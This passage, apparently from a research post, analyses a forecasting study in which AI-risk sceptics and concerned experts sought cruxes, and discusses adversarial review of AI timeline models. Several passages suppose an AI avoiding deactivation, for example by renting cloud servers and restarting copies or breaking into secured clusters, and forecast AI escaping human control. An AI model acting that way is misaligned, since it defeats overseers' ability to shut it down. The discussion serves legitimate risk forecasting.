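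| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Participants who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The count of sceptics omits one who only corrected a typing error.

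All six of the concerned group's revisions went in the same direction, which would happen 3% of the time if each direction were equally likely. But three of the six participants gave the same reason, that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Counting the shared reason once leaves at most four separate reasons, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.125. Half of the revisions came from news that would have reached these people without any collaboration.

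### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and then the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

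A question's value of information measures how much its answer should change a person's estimate on average. Let p be today's estimate and q the estimate after the answer. The size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. A question scores low if its answer would change nothing, or if the answer that would change a lot is very unlikely.

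The crux that did most to bring opponents together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. A concerned participant, given the alias Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a yes at 31.5%. A yes would raise Yael's risk estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. The two changes score 0.0153 and 0.0036, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036, or about 0.0073.

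For Yael, learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.538, and the crux scores 1.35% of that maximum. Using a percentage of the maximum makes the two camps comparable, since someone who already puts the risk at 0.1% has very little uncertainty left to remove. The same crux scored only about 0.01% of the maximum for a sceptic with the alias Blake, who put the risk at 0.20% and expected to revise it to 0.22% if the crux resolved yes and 0.196% if it resolved no.

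Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would change the gap between Yael and Blake, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. Their combined estimate of 22% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. On the study's logarithmic scale for disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35%.

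The expected gap shrinks only because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely a yes is. By Yael's odds, Yael's two possible estimates must average to the current one, 22.9%, if Yael is rational, so the expected gap doesn't shrink. By Blake's odds, it falls to 20.9 points. So opponents should expect a crux to bring them together only if they predict different answers to it. In a model review, the equivalent is a parameter for which the two sides predict different measurements.

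Even so, this was the best crux available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. But its wording is loose enough that two people who agree on it could still disagree later about whether it has happened. An AI might avoid deactivation by renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting itself whenever someone shuts down one copy, or it might have to break into secured computer clusters, which is much harder.

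Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate if they learned that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government had required AI systems to be tested before release. Among the questions that would have an answer by 2030, each side's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate in response, so the question was expected to widen disagreement by about a tenth for the median pair.

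The participants' statements about what would change their minds were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three later lowered them because of political attention to AI. Opponents who promise to accept a test's result may also find that they meant something else, which is a good reason for the arbiter to write the promise down.

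### What the two sides still disagreed about

The researchers found moderate evidence that the sides had not misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed much the same best arguments for the other side as that side listed for itself. Some participants still thought their opponents had missed the point, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. But ignorance of the opposing case was probably not the main cause of the more than hundredfold gap between the groups.

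Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap, since resolving any one crux would close only a few per cent of it. Disagreements about later decades and centuries explained more.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
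| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in wellbeing, are fairly close. The sceptics also expected powerful AI this century, but thought it would take much longer to gain physical abilities, spread through the economy and escape human control. A reviewer who compared only the groups' forecasts for 2100 could mistake a disagreement about timing for one about whether AI is dangerous at all.

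Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to different general views about how the world works. The sceptics thought humanity would die out by 2100 only if many separate things went wrong, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought humanity would survive only if many things went right, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for others. Soares and Carlsmith had similarly disagreed about whether to break down the argument for catastrophe or the argument for survival.

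Better evidence about one parameter won't settle a dispute of that kind. Both camps were divided even on what very fast economic growth would imply. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk because it would suggest that people were controlling powerful AI successfully, and four thought it would make no difference. In a model, this disagreement is about the equation that links growth to risk, so the two sides could agree on every parameter value without resolving it.

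### What has happened since

At least one of the cruxes seems to have an answer. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, or one of the unsolved problems on the mathematician David Hilbert's list. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

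The sceptics were more accurate on a question where one might have expected the concerned group to do better, though a single result is weak evidence of either group's skill. The result shouldn't bring the groups' estimates together either. In 2023 the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%. The institute could now ask the same people whether their estimates changed as little as they had predicted.

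Both sides in the earlier tournament also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up LEAP, a panel that surveys AI experts repeatedly. In November 2025 an outsider with no formal role read the institute's *Introducing LEAP* and pointed out an error that the research team had missed. The institute had reported some answers as the probabilities of different scenarios, although it had never asked the respondents for probabilities. It changed the wording in response.

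There may be joint reviews of timeline or takeoff models that have attracted little notice. The best-known dispute over such a model, between titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters, mostly took the form of critique and reply. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's corrections, but they chose which ones, and neither side had to search for errors whose correction would weaken its own case.

### Does it cure selective scrutiny?

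The 2023 study can't show whether opponents find a model's errors more evenly than allies do, because its participants were comparing beliefs and had no shared model to correct. It does show how hard it is to balance the effort, since the median sceptic put in more than twice as many hours as the median concerned participant. Suppose that, in the model with ten errors, the reviewer who dislikes late dates has less time and finds only 30% of the errors that make the date too late and 10% of the others. The opposing reviewer still finds 60% of the errors that make it too early and 20% of the others. Together they find 64% of the errors that make the date too early and 44% of those that make it too late, which leaves the date 0.8 years too late on average. That is half the bias of the one-sided review, and equal hours might have removed the rest.

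Opponents can also share a blind spot. Superforecasters and experts disagreed strongly about the risk from AI, but both groups underestimated its progress in mathematics. If neither side questions an assumption, the log will contain no dispute about it, and readers may think it is settled. The list of unchecked parameters should therefore include every value that both sides accepted without examining it.

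The choice of participants matters just as much. The institute recruited people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer much from its two groups about how common each view is. A funder's staff may also tend to refer people who make arguments the staff already find convincing. An organiser of a model review could publish the selection rule and include some specialists who have never taken a side. Isch and colleagues found that participants put great weight on choosing open-minded adversaries. This makes a collaboration more pleasant, but it could exclude a stubborn critic who has found the worst error. Isch and colleagues also suggest that if a theory's main defenders refuse to take part, a project can recruit the defenders' less prominent collaborators.

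Pressure to agree can make a model less accurate. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that when proponents of rival theories of consciousness collaborate, they may settle for a test that is peripheral to the theories because they want one on which every theory makes a prediction. Reviewers of a timeline model could similarly spend weeks on METR's measurements, which both sides accept as relevant, and avoid the threshold for replacing a company's coders, which nobody knows how to test.

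Averaging the two groups' estimates is no better, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of their final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, but the geometric mean is 1.5%, and neither figure follows from any evidence the participants exchanged. When opponents can't agree on a parameter, the arbiter should leave both values in the log and run the model with each. Readers can then see how much of the final gap comes from that parameter, which a compromise value would hide.

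### Opponents or open bounties

A bounty for errors is much cheaper than a joint review. The AI Futures Project paid two critics of its timeline models $500 each, while the 2023 study took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time if the median hours are typical. A bounty is also open to people the organisers would not have thought to invite. It works best for bugs, because the finder can demonstrate the error and the sponsor can check it quickly.

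Bounties don't balance the search for errors, since anyone can enter and the model's reputation determines who does. The sponsor usually decides which submissions deserve payment, so a modeller who dislikes late dates could demand more proof from critics who argue for them. An arbiter whom both sides trust removes that conflict of interest. Opponents working together are better suited than bounties to reviewing thresholds and equations, where each side has to explain its choice to someone who would have chosen differently.

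The modellers could offer the same payment for errors in either direction and have two opponents and an arbiter judge the submissions without seeing who sent them. If nearly all the submissions still move the predicted date later, the modellers could pay someone to spend a fixed number of hours looking for errors that make it too late. They should pay for the hours regardless of what the search finds, because paying for each error in the neglected direction would encourage weak submissions.
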